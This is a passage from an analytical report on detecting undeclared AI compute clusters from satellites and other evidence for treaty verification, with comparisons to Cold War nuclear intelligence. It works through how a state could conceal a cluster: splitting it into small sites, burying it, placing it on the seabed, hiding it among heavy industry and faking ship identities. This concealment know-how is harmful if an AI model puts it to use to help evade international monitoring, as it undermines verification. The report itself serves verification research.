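Those four were the only sites below 10 MW in the sample, so the test didn't cover sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, and the true limit could be well below 10 MW. A perfect score above 10 MW doesn't rule out misses either. If the sample had 30 large sites, for example, the real miss rate could still be as high as 10%. Koopmanschap and Barten also give no false-alarm rate, so nobody can tell how the classifier would perform on a list of 10,000 candidates.

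They use the result to estimate what they call an enforcement breaking point, the size below which a method stops working. For satellite surveillance they put it at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 10 MW. Their explanation is that cooling equipment changes with size:

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Typical cooling | How unusual it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Odd on a building of only 2,000 m² |
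| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Common on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 100 kW | Small outdoor condensers | Unremarkable, and the whole site fits in a 12-metre container |

The argument for the 10 MW case is that only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. But the United States has nearly 6 million commercial buildings, so 3% is well over 100,000 buildings. Most of their towers are small rooftop units, which Koopmanschap and Barten say look different from the tall arrays at a data center. A cooling tower on a smaller building would be a much more useful clue in a desert than in a suburb.

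Their conclusion is weaker when the owner is trying to hide the facility. They say that hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents "cannot be ruled out", although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They acknowledge that the 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis, that intelligence agencies may do better than open research, and that they have not investigated concealment in depth.

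They note that a search of electricity records will not find an off-grid site. But such a site has to include a power plant, which their 10 MW limit does not take into account. For a large gas-fired site, the plant may be easier to find than the data center.

The number of untraced chips also limits how large a hidden cluster could be. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which 15.7 million can be traced to an owner. They expect further work could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. If all of those were H100s in one place, they would draw about 1.4 GW. A hidden 1 GW cluster would need most of them, while a 10 MW cluster would need about 1%.

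### How Epoch AI finds data centers

Epoch AI runs the largest public search. On 3 December 2026, it estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (90% confidence interval 30–79%). A year earlier the figure was 15%, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By mid-November 2026 the database had 96 sites, 76 of them operating and 20 under construction, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*.

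This is impressive progress for a small non-profit, but very little of it shows what satellites can find on their own. Epoch AI usually gets its leads from company announcements, news reports, other databases, social media posts and its own earlier research. Permits then provide addresses and blueprints, and satellite images show what is on the ground. Epoch AI does not publish the share of sites that came from each source, but most of the discoveries it describes began with a written source. For example, its researchers learned of Amazon's data centers in Mississippi from The New York Times.

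The Mississippi case also shows how satellite images can help once researchers have a lead. The researchers knew only that some of the sites were in Madison County. In satellite images of the county, they noticed a large area of freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings on it because they matched an Amazon data center in Indiana. Finding a secret site in China this way would be harder, because China is about 5,000 times as large as Madison County, which covers about 1,900 square kilometres, and the site might not match any known design.

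Epoch AI has also found sites by accident. While looking for part of a Meta data center in an Ohio business park, its researchers came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby. They discovered these sites from images, but in a place where anyone would expect data centers.

Epoch AI concentrates on large sites, mostly in the United States, and generally leaves out those that opened before 2024, so the missing 54% isn't a measure of what satellites can't detect. But Epoch AI also says that it may miss obscure sites, and that the many data centers below 100 MW could add up to a lot of computing capacity. The 100 MW figure is ten times Koopmanschap and Barten's limit, which suggests that recognising a data center in an image is much easier than finding it in the first place.

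### Optimists and sceptics

In late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, the number, type and power consumption of the chips are all hard to determine from the images. The Federation is more positive about tracking construction, but considers ordinary photographs poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch. It also describes automated detection as mainly conceptual so far, because software would need many training images and would still have to distinguish data centers from other industrial buildings.

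By contrast, Epoch AI thinks large data centers can be found because of their cooling equipment, and Koopmanschap and Barten say satellite surveillance is reliable above 10 MW.

Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides are discussing different tasks. Heim and Pilz's objections concern measuring what is inside a building, which matters little to someone who only needs to know that the building exists. Epoch AI's confidence comes from sites that it already had reason to examine. The sceptics have the better case on whether photographs can be used to find an unknown site. The best evidence against them is the nitrogen dioxide search that ranked xAI's Southaven turbines first or second in the contiguous United States, but it applies only to large, new, gas-fired sites without good catalysts.

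A blind test would help to settle whether satellites can find undeclared sites. Analysts could search a few provinces or states using satellite data alone, with no access to news or permits, and someone else could compare their list with Epoch AI's. The comparison would give a detection rate and a false-alarm rate for real sites.

### Industries that resemble a self-powered cluster

Many industries use hundreds of megawatts around the clock, and some generate the power themselves. The table lists those most likely to be mistaken for an undeclared site. The distinguishing features are typical of each industry, but individual plants vary.

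| Facility | What it has in common with a cluster | What usually separates it |
|---|---|---|
| Power station for the public grid | Turbines or a reactor, exhaust gases, warm water | Transmission lines leading away, no large halls |
| Gas-processing plant or gas-export terminal | Rows of turbines, large coolers, a gas pipeline | Tall columns, flares, big storage tanks, and jetties or pipelines that carry the product away |
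| Aluminium smelter | Steady use of up to several gigawatts, often with its own power station, in very long halls | Ore silos, a port or railway, fume-treatment equipment along the halls |
| Steel or cement works | Strong, constant heat | Furnaces or kilns, heaps of raw material, much hotter surfaces |
| Chip factory, paper mill or chemical plant | Steady load, cooling towers | Chemical or gas tanks, wood piles, heavy traffic |
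| Bitcoin mine | Halls full of chips, with fans and transformers | Often cheaper buildings with few or no backup generators |
| Data center for other work | Nearly everything | Often nothing visible from above |

Sharp images rule out most factories, but bitcoin mines are harder to rule out. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each, and some reach 500 MW. A lack of backup generators helps identify bitcoin mines on the grid, but an off-grid AI cluster might not have separate backup generators either.

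Ordinary data centers are the most common source of false alarms. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335–1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, which was probably an undercount because it left out many company-owned and Chinese sites. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers. Size helps identify AI sites that draw around a gigawatt, since few other uses of computers need that much power in one place, but it helps very little at 10 MW.

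Scher and Thiergart also suggest that a data center may stay within a narrow temperature range all day because its chips run constantly. This would help rule out offices and warehouses, but not smelters or off-grid bitcoin mines, which also run constantly. A smelter's metal would solidify if the power were off for more than a few hours, and off-grid mines have no electricity prices to respond to.

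SatVu plans to offer thermal monitoring of data centers, blast furnaces, kilns, and oil and gas sites, according to DataCentreNews UK. Analysts could use an archive of these images to learn how each industry's heat varies through the day and the year before they have to judge an unfamiliar site.

### Searching at sea

The ocean has far fewer fixed industrial sites than the land, but it covers 361 million square kilometres. A wide Sentinel-1 radar image might cover 50,000 square kilometres, so covering the ocean once would take more than 7,000 of them. It would take about 1.8 million high-resolution commercial photographs, at 200 square kilometres each. Sentinel-1 mostly images land, coasts and busy sea lanes, and nobody routinely photographs the open ocean at high resolution.

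A floating cluster would be easy to notice in a radar image of a calm sea. An analyst could then check its position against the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which ships use to broadcast their identity and location by radio. A large object with no signal would deserve a closer look. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, note that agencies already combine radar and AIS like this to enforce sanctions and fishing rules.

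A missing signal is weak evidence on its own, because most industrial fishing vessels do not appear in public tracking data. A cluster could also falsely broadcast the identity of a storage tanker.

A stationary object is more suspicious, and months of radar images would separate fixed objects from passing ships. There are tens of thousands of fixed structures at sea, but most are charted wind turbines or oil and gas platforms. Suppose 500 can't be explained and one of those is a hidden cluster. The test used earlier, with its 95% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate, would give only five false alarms, and a flagged object would have a 16% chance of being the cluster instead of 0.9%. Night lights and warm water could then help narrow the list, since the open sea has few fixed sources of heat.

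Fuel deliveries might reveal a gas-powered cluster even if it moved. The cluster would burn the cargo of a large gas carrier about every 17 days. The world has only several hundred such ships, and nearly all of them sail between known terminals, so one that repeatedly unloaded in an empty part of the ocean would stand out.

### Clusters on the seabed

Radar and ordinary cameras can't see a data center on the seabed. Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents there. They assume 75–100 sealed pods at a depth of about 35 metres, spread over 1.7–9 hectares and drawing a total of 150–200 MW through a cable from the shore. A satellite could therefore look for the power plant on the coast instead.

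They conclude that thermal satellites would probably miss the pods in open coastal water. In their calculation, a 200 MW cluster 100 metres wide, whose heat mixes through the top 10 metres, warms the water by

200 × 10⁶ W / (4.0 × 10⁶ J/m³K × 0.17 m/s × 100 m × 10 m) ≈ 0.3 °C

in a current of 0.17 metres per second. That is within the natural variation in sea temperature, and most coastal currents are faster. In nearly still water, the warming from a 150 MW cluster 300 metres wide could reach 2.4 °C in summer, so calm bays and lakes would be poor hiding places.

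The conclusion is less certain for a 1 GW cluster. In the same layout, it would need a current of about 0.8 metres per second to keep the warming below 0.3 °C, unless the operator spread the pods over a wider area. Teague and colleagues also compare the warming with natural variation at a single moment, but averaging a hundred images would reduce random variation of 0.4 °C to about 0.04 °C if the images were independent. They would not be entirely independent, but a fixed warm patch of 0.3 °C might well become detectable after a year or two.

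Listening for the pods' transformers would also be difficult. Teague and colleagues estimate that a floating microphone would have to be within 5–20 kilometres of them, usually inside the other country's territorial waters. They also note that ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies.

They consider construction and maintenance the best opportunities for detection. Perhaps 20–30 ships in the world can lay the power cables such a site needs, and a similar number of shipyards could probably build the pods. Large training clusters also need frequent repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour.

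The case for detecting a site through maintenance is weaker than the case for detecting it during construction. Teague and colleagues expect repairs to bring ships back regularly, but they accept that a rich state could install enough spare chips and cables to avoid most visits. Servers in Microsoft's sealed capsule failed at about an eighth of the normal rate, although a dry, sealed atmosphere does not prevent faults in optical links. Teague and colleagues judge that a state would find it easier to hide a cluster underground or in an ordinary industrial building, which seems right.

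### Does a hidden cluster need a gigawatt?

Smaller sites are much harder to find, and a single training run may need far less than a gigawatt. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

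An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic long used for training. At 40% utilisation, a realistic figure for a large run, 10,000 of them perform 4 × 10¹⁸ a second, so 10²⁶ operations take

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁸) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds

or about 290 days. A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws 10 MW by Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate, and closer to 15 MW with all its networking and cooling. With 8-bit arithmetic, which Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs now use, the same cluster could finish in about half the time if it kept up the same utilisation. A gigawatt of H100s would need only about four days.

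Newer chips further reduce the power needed for a given amount of computing. Epoch AI estimates that Google's Omaha site has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of IT power and will have 904,000 on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. That would raise capacity from about 840 H100-equivalents per megawatt to 2,290. At the later ratio, 10,000 H100-equivalents would need only 4.4 MW of IT power, which is in the range where Clymer's sample had no sites.

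Most of the methods described so far would not work at this size. The table scales the traces from a 1 GW load down to 10 MW.

| Trace | 1 GW | 10 MW | Approximate detection limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOx from simple-cycle turbines at 25 ppm | 420 kg an hour | 4 kg an hour | 100–400 kg an hour |
| Carbon dioxide from the same turbines | 530 tonnes an hour | 5 tonnes an hour | 100 tonnes an hour, GHGSat's target |
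| Surface warming if the data halls' heat goes into the sea | 25 km² K | 0.25 km² K | Probably above 0.6 km² K in tidal water |
| Running turbines of 16 MW each | About 60 | 1 | About 5 in one VIIRS pixel |
| Area of solar panels | 100 km² | 1 km² | Visible at both sizes, but common at the smaller one |

One small turbine beside a plain building is normal at thousands of factories and gas fields. A state that could wait most of a year for one model would have little reason to build a conspicuous gigawatt plant.

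But a competitive AI project needs compute for more than its final training run. Researchers also run experiments, restart failed runs and use many chips to operate the finished model. Kaplan himself called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A project with a 10 MW cluster might reproduce a model like those of 2026, but it would struggle to keep up with companies that have a hundred times as much computing capacity.

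Estimates of how much a state could hide vary widely. In their summary of Plan A, a proposal for a verified US–China agreement, Rodriguez and Cox say that about 99% of AI computing capacity is in large data centers that governments could declare. If the other 1% of capacity corresponds to 1% of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's estimate, it would be about 200,000 chips, enough for 20 clusters of 10,000.

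The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind Plan A, allows for a much larger diversion. It estimates that China could acquire 0.1–1.4% of the world's computing capacity without giving the United States unambiguous evidence if it started a year before an agreement, according to a passage quoted in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*. Its median estimate was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, not accounting for later detection. The group calls its modelling of covert projects very uncertain.

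If the chips were H100s, 1.5 million of them would draw about 2 GW. A state could put them in one or two very large sites or divide them among 150 sites of 10,000 each. Dividing them would make each site much harder to find but give investigators 150 chances to find one. If each site had even a 5% chance of discovery, independently of the others, the chance that all of them stayed hidden would be about 1 in 2,000. At the same 5%, a state with only one small cluster would have a 95% chance of keeping it secret.

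## Secret reactors and enrichment plants, and the limits of concealment

Governments have previously hidden plants that used as much power as a large AI cluster. Starting in the 1940s, the Soviet Union built plutonium reactors and uranium-enrichment plants in closed cities that it left off its maps, and the CIA spent years working out where they were and how much they could produce. One of these reactors could give off 1–2 GW of heat. The largest enrichment plants of the period pumped uranium as a gas through thousands of porous barriers, a process called gaseous diffusion, and a single plant could draw more than 2 GW of electricity. Nearly all of that electricity became heat, as it does in a data center.

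### Vapour, warm water and hot roofs

In the late 1990s governments agreed to negotiate a ban on making plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons, and researchers asked whether they could use civilian satellites to check that old plants stayed shut. Zhang and von Hippel (2000), in *Using commercial imaging satellites to detect the operation of plutonium-production reactors*, concluded that satellites could tell whether large production reactors and diffusion plants were running. Their companion report, *Using Commercial Observation Satellites to Verify that Uranium Enrichment Gaseous Diffusion Plants*, limits the claim to cases without "significant concealment efforts".

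Some of the evidence came from declassified photographs taken by Corona, an early US spy satellite programme, which were about as sharp as the best commercial images of 2000. One, in Zhang's *Uses of Commercial Satellite Imagery in FMCT Verification* (2000), shows vapour above the cooling towers of two reactors at Tomsk-7 in Siberia in September 1971. The reactors produced an average of about 1,200 and 1,900 MW of heat, and the tower tops were about 30 metres wide. Zhang argues that some vapour should always be visible where it leaves a tower of this kind, because the air inside is saturated. Judging a plant's power from the vapour is harder. In fieldwork in Georgia for the Multispectral Thermal Imager, plume models did worse with small plumes and gusty winds, according to *Plant Vogtle cooling tower studies*.

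Corona also photographed China's Jiuquan reactor while it was under construction. Four cooling towers were complete in October 1965 and all six by September 1967.

Zhang estimates that a cooling pond for a reactor without towers needs to cover 2–8 square kilometres to get rid of 1 GW of heat. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, Landsat images showed that warm water had stopped flowing into the plant's cooling pond, which meant all four reactors were off.

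Landsat also recorded warm water in a lake that Soviet planners had chosen to help conceal Mayak, the country's first plutonium complex. In November 1945 Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project, wrote to his superiors urging them to build beside Lake Kyzyltash, because steam from cooling towers would reveal the plant. The letter appears in Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*. Cooling with lake water avoided the steam, but Landsat detected a plume up to 10 °C warmer than the rest of the lake in August 1987 and up to 15 °C warmer in May 1993.

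The 1993 image also shows that warm water alone does not prove plutonium production. Mayak's last military plutonium reactor had closed in 1990, so the plume must have had another source, probably the isotope-making reactors that kept running.

Zhang also reports two failures. The Carnegie Endowment compared Landsat images of a 60 MW research reactor at Brookhaven, near New York, taken on a day when it was running and a day when it was off, and found no convincing difference. Zhang found no clear heat from the roof of China's Lanzhou diffusion plant in an image from February 1989. The plant would have used up to about 86 MW, but its main building was only 60 metres wide, half the width of a Landsat pixel at the time. He could not tell whether the plant was off or its heat was too faint to detect.

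### The roofs at Portsmouth

The Portsmouth diffusion plant in Ohio was a much easier target. It used about 2,260 MW at full output, in three buildings that each covered more than 11 hectares. For *Monitoring Large Enrichment Plants Using Thermal Imagery from Commercial Satellites*, Bernstein (2001) found about 200 Landsat images of the plant from 1988 to 1998. All but 50 were unusable, mainly because of cloud, and he analysed two of the 50. The table shows how much warmer each roof was than the average for the scene.

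| Building | 16 February 1991 | 12 March 1994 | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 333 | 11.8 °C | 21.7 °C | Little change |
| 330 | 11.6 °C | 19.7 °C | In use on both dates |
| 326 | 11.1 °C | 17.7 °C | 85–90% of its stages shut down by 1994 |

All three buildings stood out clearly on both dates. The contrast was smaller in 1991, probably because of the wind. Bernstein calculated that a steady wind of 6.7 metres per second could cool the roofs by about 15 °C.

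The last row shows that the roof of building 326 was still 17.7 °C above the surroundings in 1994, after the operators had switched off most of the equipment inside. It was only 4 °C cooler than the roof of the busy neighbouring building, and the supplier's image processing could account for 2 of those degrees. Much of the warmth in 1994 must have come from the sun, or from heating and other services that stayed on. Bernstein acknowledges that he had no image of the buildings standing idle, which would be the most useful comparison.

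He did estimate how warm the machinery alone would make a roof, by balancing the heat that comes up through it against the heat it loses to the air and by radiation:

k(I − R) / d = C(R − A) + εσ(R⁴ − A⁴)

I is the temperature of the air under the ceiling, R that of the roof and A that of the outside air. The roof's thickness d is 0.1 metres, its conductivity k is 0.5 watts per metre per degree, and C, the rate of heat loss to still air, is 10 watts per square metre per degree. The last term is radiation, with an emissivity ε of 0.9 and temperatures in kelvin. With 60 °C under the ceiling and 4 °C outside, the roof settles at 18 °C, which is 14 °C warmer than the outside air. On a 35 °C day, the roof is only 6 °C warmer.

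In the colder case, about 210 watts of heat escape through each square metre of roof. Portsmouth used about 6,000 watts per square metre of building, so only 3–4% of its heat left through the roof. The cooling towers removed most of the rest.

A data hall's roof would give off far less heat. If the air beneath it is at 35 °C and modern insulation lets through 0.25 watts per square metre per degree, a twentieth of Bernstein's figure, the same equation gives a roof only about 0.5 °C warmer than outside air at 4 °C. Portsmouth is therefore a poor guide to data center roofs, and an analyst would do better to look at the cooling equipment.

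Bernstein concluded that thermal images could help decide when to inspect a plant but were not reliable enough to use alone. He found only about five suitable images a year and listed several ways an operator could change a roof's temperature.

### Yongbyon's river and Gansu's steam

Much smaller heat sources have been visible in favourable conditions. *North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Facility* (Liu and Bermudez, 2017) reported that North Korea had very likely restarted its plutonium reactor. The river beside the reactor was mostly frozen, but an ordinary satellite photograph from 22 January 2017 showed a strip of open water running downstream from the reactor's cooling outlet.

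The reactor produces only about 20–25 MW of heat. By the surface formula used earlier for warm-water plumes, 20 MW would keep half a square kilometre of water 1 °C warmer, which would be hard for Landsat to detect in moving water. Ice made the temperature difference visible. Liu and Bermudez knew exactly where to look, because analysts had watched Yongbyon for decades, but they could not estimate the reactor's power because they knew neither the flow of the water nor its temperature.

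A more recent case is a plant in Gansu Province that China began building in 2015 to extract plutonium and uranium from used reactor fuel. The first unit looked complete in 2024, but China did not announce that it had started. Kobayashi (2026), in *Satellite Image Analysis*, reports that satellites have seen regular steam from equipment beside the unit since January 2026. The process involves heating nitric acid to about 90 °C, so he concludes that the unit is probably running.

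This is reasonable but indirect evidence, because the steam comes from boilers, which engineers also run to test a plant before any fuel goes in. Kobayashi could not tell whether the neighbouring fuel-making plant, which also looked finished, was operating.

### Estimating a secret plant's power from a magazine

Before thermal satellites existed, the CIA estimated the power of Soviet enrichment plants from their electricity supply. Lowenhaupt's *The Decryption of a Picture* describes how Charles Reeves, a former Boston power engineer, did this from a photograph published in the Soviet magazine *Ogonëk* in July 1958. The photograph showed the control board for the Urals power grid. Censors had taped over the names and meters.

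Reeves recognised one hydroelectric station from the layout of its power lines and worked outwards from there. He used 103 Soviet articles, reports from visiting delegations and returned prisoners of war, and photographs from high-altitude balloons. In April 1959 he estimated that the diffusion plant at Verkh-Neyvinsk received 1,000 MW, give or take 15%. That July a U-2 spy plane photographed the plant, and the images showed that his estimate was about 10% too high.

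This is far more accurate than the satellite estimate of the heat from China's Haiyang nuclear plant, which was roughly 40% of the true figure. But the more accurate method required a plant connected to a public grid, and the CIA already knew where that plant was. The nearest equivalent for a cluster that made its own power would be to trace its fuel.

### Krasnoyarsk-26

In 1950 the Soviet Union started building a plutonium complex, known as Krasnoyarsk-26, inside a mountain beside the Yenisei River in Siberia. Its reactors lay 200–250 metres underground, according to Atomic Archive's *C.I.S.'s Nuclear Facilities*. By 1953 more than 27,000 prisoners were working there, Bukharin writes.

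It is unclear what first drew the CIA to the area. Atomic sites near Krasnoyarsk were among the targets it chose for U-2 flights on 27 May 1957, according to the CIA's *Mission to Birch Woods*. That year it also obtained an account from someone who had been inside the complex, possibly a German prisoner of war who had since gone home. *CIA Debriefed Soviet H-Bomb Eye-Witness in 1957* (Burr, 2018) summarises the account, in which the informant described eight watchtowers, entirely underground workshops, and "tremendous heat" rising from the lift shaft.

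The heat almost certainly did not come from a working reactor, because plutonium production only began in 1958. The CIA therefore had a person's description of the inside about seven years after construction began and before the plant had made any plutonium. None of these accounts suggests that anyone found the site by measuring heat from above.

Burial did not hide the rest of the complex either, because tens of thousands of people could not live there unnoticed for long. A declassified CIA photographic report describes a residential and industrial area about 16 kilometres long and 2 kilometres wide, with road, rail and air links.

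The reactors' cooling water carried their heat into the Yenisei. In Rush's *A Letter From Krasnoyarsk*, a schoolteacher from the village opposite the outlet recalls that people liked to swim and fish there because the water was warm, although both were officially forbidden. A river this large soon dilutes the heat. At a flow of about 3,000 cubic metres per second, 2 GW of heat would warm the fully mixed river by less than 0.2 °C, so a thermal sensor would have to detect the plume close to the outlet. The river also carried radioactivity, which a 1990 investigation traced for more than 800 kilometres downstream, according to a report in the archive of the Federation of American Scientists.

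### Al Kibar

Syria's reactor at Al Kibar, near the Euphrates, gave off no heat because it never ran. Israel bombed it in September 2007, and US intelligence officials explained the following April how they had identified it.

Construction had begun in about 2001. In 2005 the United States received reports of a joint Syrian and North Korean project somewhere in the region, and analysts searched satellite images for it. They found a large building they could not explain. Its plain outer walls and roof hid the shape of a reactor, and it had no cooling tower or heavy power lines. In the spring of 2007 the United States obtained photographs taken inside the building, which showed a reactor much like the one at Yongbyon.

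Analysts had found the building in satellite images, but only after other intelligence narrowed the search, and the images could not show what it was for. Photographs from the ground revealed its purpose about six years after construction began. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency later found uranium particles at the site, and in 2011 the agency concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor.

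If the reactor had started, its cooling water might have noticeably warmed the Euphrates near the outlet, but Israel did not want to wait for that. A government looking for a hidden AI cluster would have a similar problem, because data halls produce most of their heat only once the chips are working. By the time an analyst had enough clear images to be confident, the operator might have trained a model and copied it elsewhere.

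### Why centrifuges escaped

Enrichment plants became much harder to find once states replaced gaseous diffusion with centrifuges, which separate uranium by spinning it at high speed. Bernstein estimated that a centrifuge plant needs about a tenth of the power and roof area of a diffusion plant with the same output. Modern centrifuges use roughly 50 kilowatt-hours per unit of enrichment work, compared with about 2,400 for diffusion.

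| Technology | Power needed for Portsmouth's full output | Power needed for 1% of that output |
|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | 2,260 MW | 23 MW |
| Centrifuges, at Bernstein's ratio | About 230 MW | 2.3 MW |
| Modern centrifuges | About 50 MW | 0.5 MW |

The last figure is roughly what a very large supermarket uses. Zhang calculated that detecting the warmth of a centrifuge hall's roof would take 20-metre pixels and a temperature accuracy of 0.1 °C. SatVu's HotSat satellites, with 3.5-metre pixels, meet the first requirement, but the second is harder to meet. If HotSat's random error were 2 °C per pixel, the limit reported for the first satellite, averaging the 33 pixels in a 20-metre square would reduce it to about 0.35 °C. Averaging over a bigger roof would reduce the error further, but two ordinary roofs can easily differ by more than 0.1 °C just because they are made of different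 materials.

An Iranian opposition group revealed Iran's hidden centrifuge plant at Natanz in 2002, and the United States, Britain and France announced in 2009 that their intelligence services had found another at Fordow. Satellites became more useful once the locations were public. In 2021, analysts tracked work on a new centrifuge hall deep under a mountain at Natanz by studying its surroundings, and estimated that it was 18 to 24 months from completion, according to Defense One's *How AI Is Revealing the Secrets of Iran's Nascent Centrifuge Factory* (2021).

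AI chips are also becoming more efficient, but how much this helps a hidden project depends on its aim. A bomb needs a roughly fixed amount of enriched uranium, so better centrifuges allowed smaller plants. Similarly, if a treaty set a fixed limit on computing, better chips would let a state exceed it with less power. At the rate of improvement Epoch AI expects at Google's Omaha site, a cluster just over the limit would need less than half the power by 2028. A state trying to keep up with the leading AI companies would gain much less, because those companies would be buying the new chips too.

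### Burying a cluster

Rock conducts heat very slowly. In a year, heat spreads only about 6 metres from a tunnel wall, and heat from a hall 200 metres down would take roughly a thousand years to reach the surface. A thermal image of the ground directly above a buried cluster would therefore show nothing unusual.

The same property stops the rock from absorbing the heat. A cluster that uses 1 GW releases about 3 × 10¹⁶ joules a year. About 0.7 cubic kilometres of rock would warm by 20 °C if it absorbed that much heat, but the heat could not spread through so much rock in time, so it has to leave in air or water. If either warms by 10 °C on the way through, the site needs about 24 cubic metres of water or 83,000 cubic metres of air per second. At 10 metres per second, that much air would need openings with a total area larger than a football pitch.

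Groundwater can also carry heat away. Kim, Jungwirth and colleagues (2016) found in *Potential Signatures and the Means of Detecting a Hypothetical Ground Source Cooled Nuclear Reactor* that this could still leave traces, though these might be faint and slow to appear. The study covered tens of megawatts, not gigawatts.

These figures exclude the power plant. Underground gas turbines would still need air and would emit the same nitrogen oxides and carbon dioxide through a stack, while a reactor would triple the heat. The builders would also have to move a lot of rock. If the data halls held 10 kilowatts of equipment per square metre and were 5 metres high, a 1 GW cluster would need half a million cubic metres of space for the halls alone. Digging that out would produce about 50,000 truckloads of rock, not counting its expansion when broken up.

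### Hiding among other industry

A cluster inside an existing industrial area gives off as much heat as one in a desert, so it is no harder to detect, but it may be much harder to identify because ordinary industry could explain the heat. The CIA's economists had a similar problem in the Urals when they tried to estimate how much power the atomic plants used by subtracting ordinary industry's share from the total. Their managers doubted that the method would ever be reliable.

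A small percentage error in estimating a large site's power use can exceed the load an analyst is looking for. If an aluminium smelter and its neighbours use 2 GW, and an analyst can estimate that to within 10%, the uncertainty is 200 MW, enough to conceal a 100 MW cluster but not a 1 GW one. Analysts could reduce the uncertainty by comparing power use with the amount of metal leaving the site, as long as the records were accurate or the shipments were visible.

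Nuclear inspectors can also look for radioactive traces. Uranium particles helped establish what the building at Al Kibar had been, and plutonium reactors leave distinctive radioactive material in rivers and air. AI inspectors would lack this kind of evidence, because training a language model leaves no residue in a data center's dust or outlet water that would show what the computers had been doing.

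### Splitting a cluster into small sites

If a 1 GW cluster were divided into 100 sites of 10 MW, each would be about the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellite surveillance to stop working. The Brookhaven result is consistent with this, since analysts could not clearly detect a 60 MW reactor with Landsat even when they knew where it was.

To train a single model, the sites would also have to exchange large amounts of data, and connecting 100 of them takes at least 99 links. For a model with a trillion parameters, one full set of updates in 16-bit numbers is 2 terabytes, which takes 160 seconds to send at 100 gigabits per second. Sites can exchange updates less often, though this usually hurts the training somewhat. Investigators could still look for the traffic and cables between sites, which a single site would not have.

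More sites also mean more people who know about them. The Soviet Union tried to keep its German scientists away from weapons work and made them wait two years before going home. According to Bukharin, the scientists still gave the West much of its early information about the Soviet nuclear sites.

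## What rival states and treaty monitors could do with the evidence

A government that finds a suspicious site must either persuade others that the site is an AI cluster or act alone. Whether they believe the claim will depend on who took the images, who else can check them, and what the accused state has agreed to allow.

### What different observers can see

| Observer | Satellite evidence | How often | What others can withhold |
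|---|---|---|---|
| Major power | Its own photographs and radar, probably sharper than anything on sale, plus all commercial images | Often, but only for a limited number of places a day | Very little, though a rival can predict most passes and hide things in time |
| State or institute that buys images | Photographs at 30 cm, radar at 25–50 cm, thermal images at 3.5 m, free public data | About daily in coarse images, on request in sharp ones | Sharp images of a whole region, if the supplier's government objects |
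| International agency | The same commercial images, plus whatever its members hand over | As for other buyers | Commercial images and members' secret intelligence |

The performance of spy satellites is secret, but a photograph of an Iranian launch site that President Trump published in 2019 gives some indication of it. Outside analysts put the photograph's resolution at about 10 centimetres, which would make the fans on a chiller easy to count. The United States also has infrared satellites that watch for missile launches day and night, but whether they could detect a field of gas turbines isn't public.

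A major power may also have unexamined images of a hidden site. Pierson (2026) writes in *Sensing the Threat* that sensors now produce more images in a day than the entire Cold War system processed in a year, and that US agencies still search them mostly by hand. She was director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which interprets US satellite images. Slow image review may limit a search of a whole country more than camera resolution does.

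The best model for an international agency is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It routinely uses satellite images to check what governments tell it and to plan inspections, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024). But the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies, as Baker and colleagues point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. An AI agency would probably depend on national intelligence agencies too, and its member states would choose what to share.

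### When governments withhold images

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 showed how quickly commercial images can become unavailable. Planet, an American company that photographs nearly all the world's land every day, delayed new images of the region by four days, then by two weeks. It described this as its own decision, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. In April it began withholding images indefinitely at the US government's request and backdated the hold to 9 March, according to news reports reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Planet Labs will indefinitely withhold satellite images related to the conflict* (2026). Vantor, its main American competitor, also restricted access but said the government had not contacted it, according to SOFX's *Planet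 Labs moves to managed distribution after US orders indefinite blackout*.

SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported that Planet restored access in July. By the end of November it was again limiting images at Washington's request, including those of Gaza and southern Lebanon, according to Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026). NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) reports that the House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate the whole industry.

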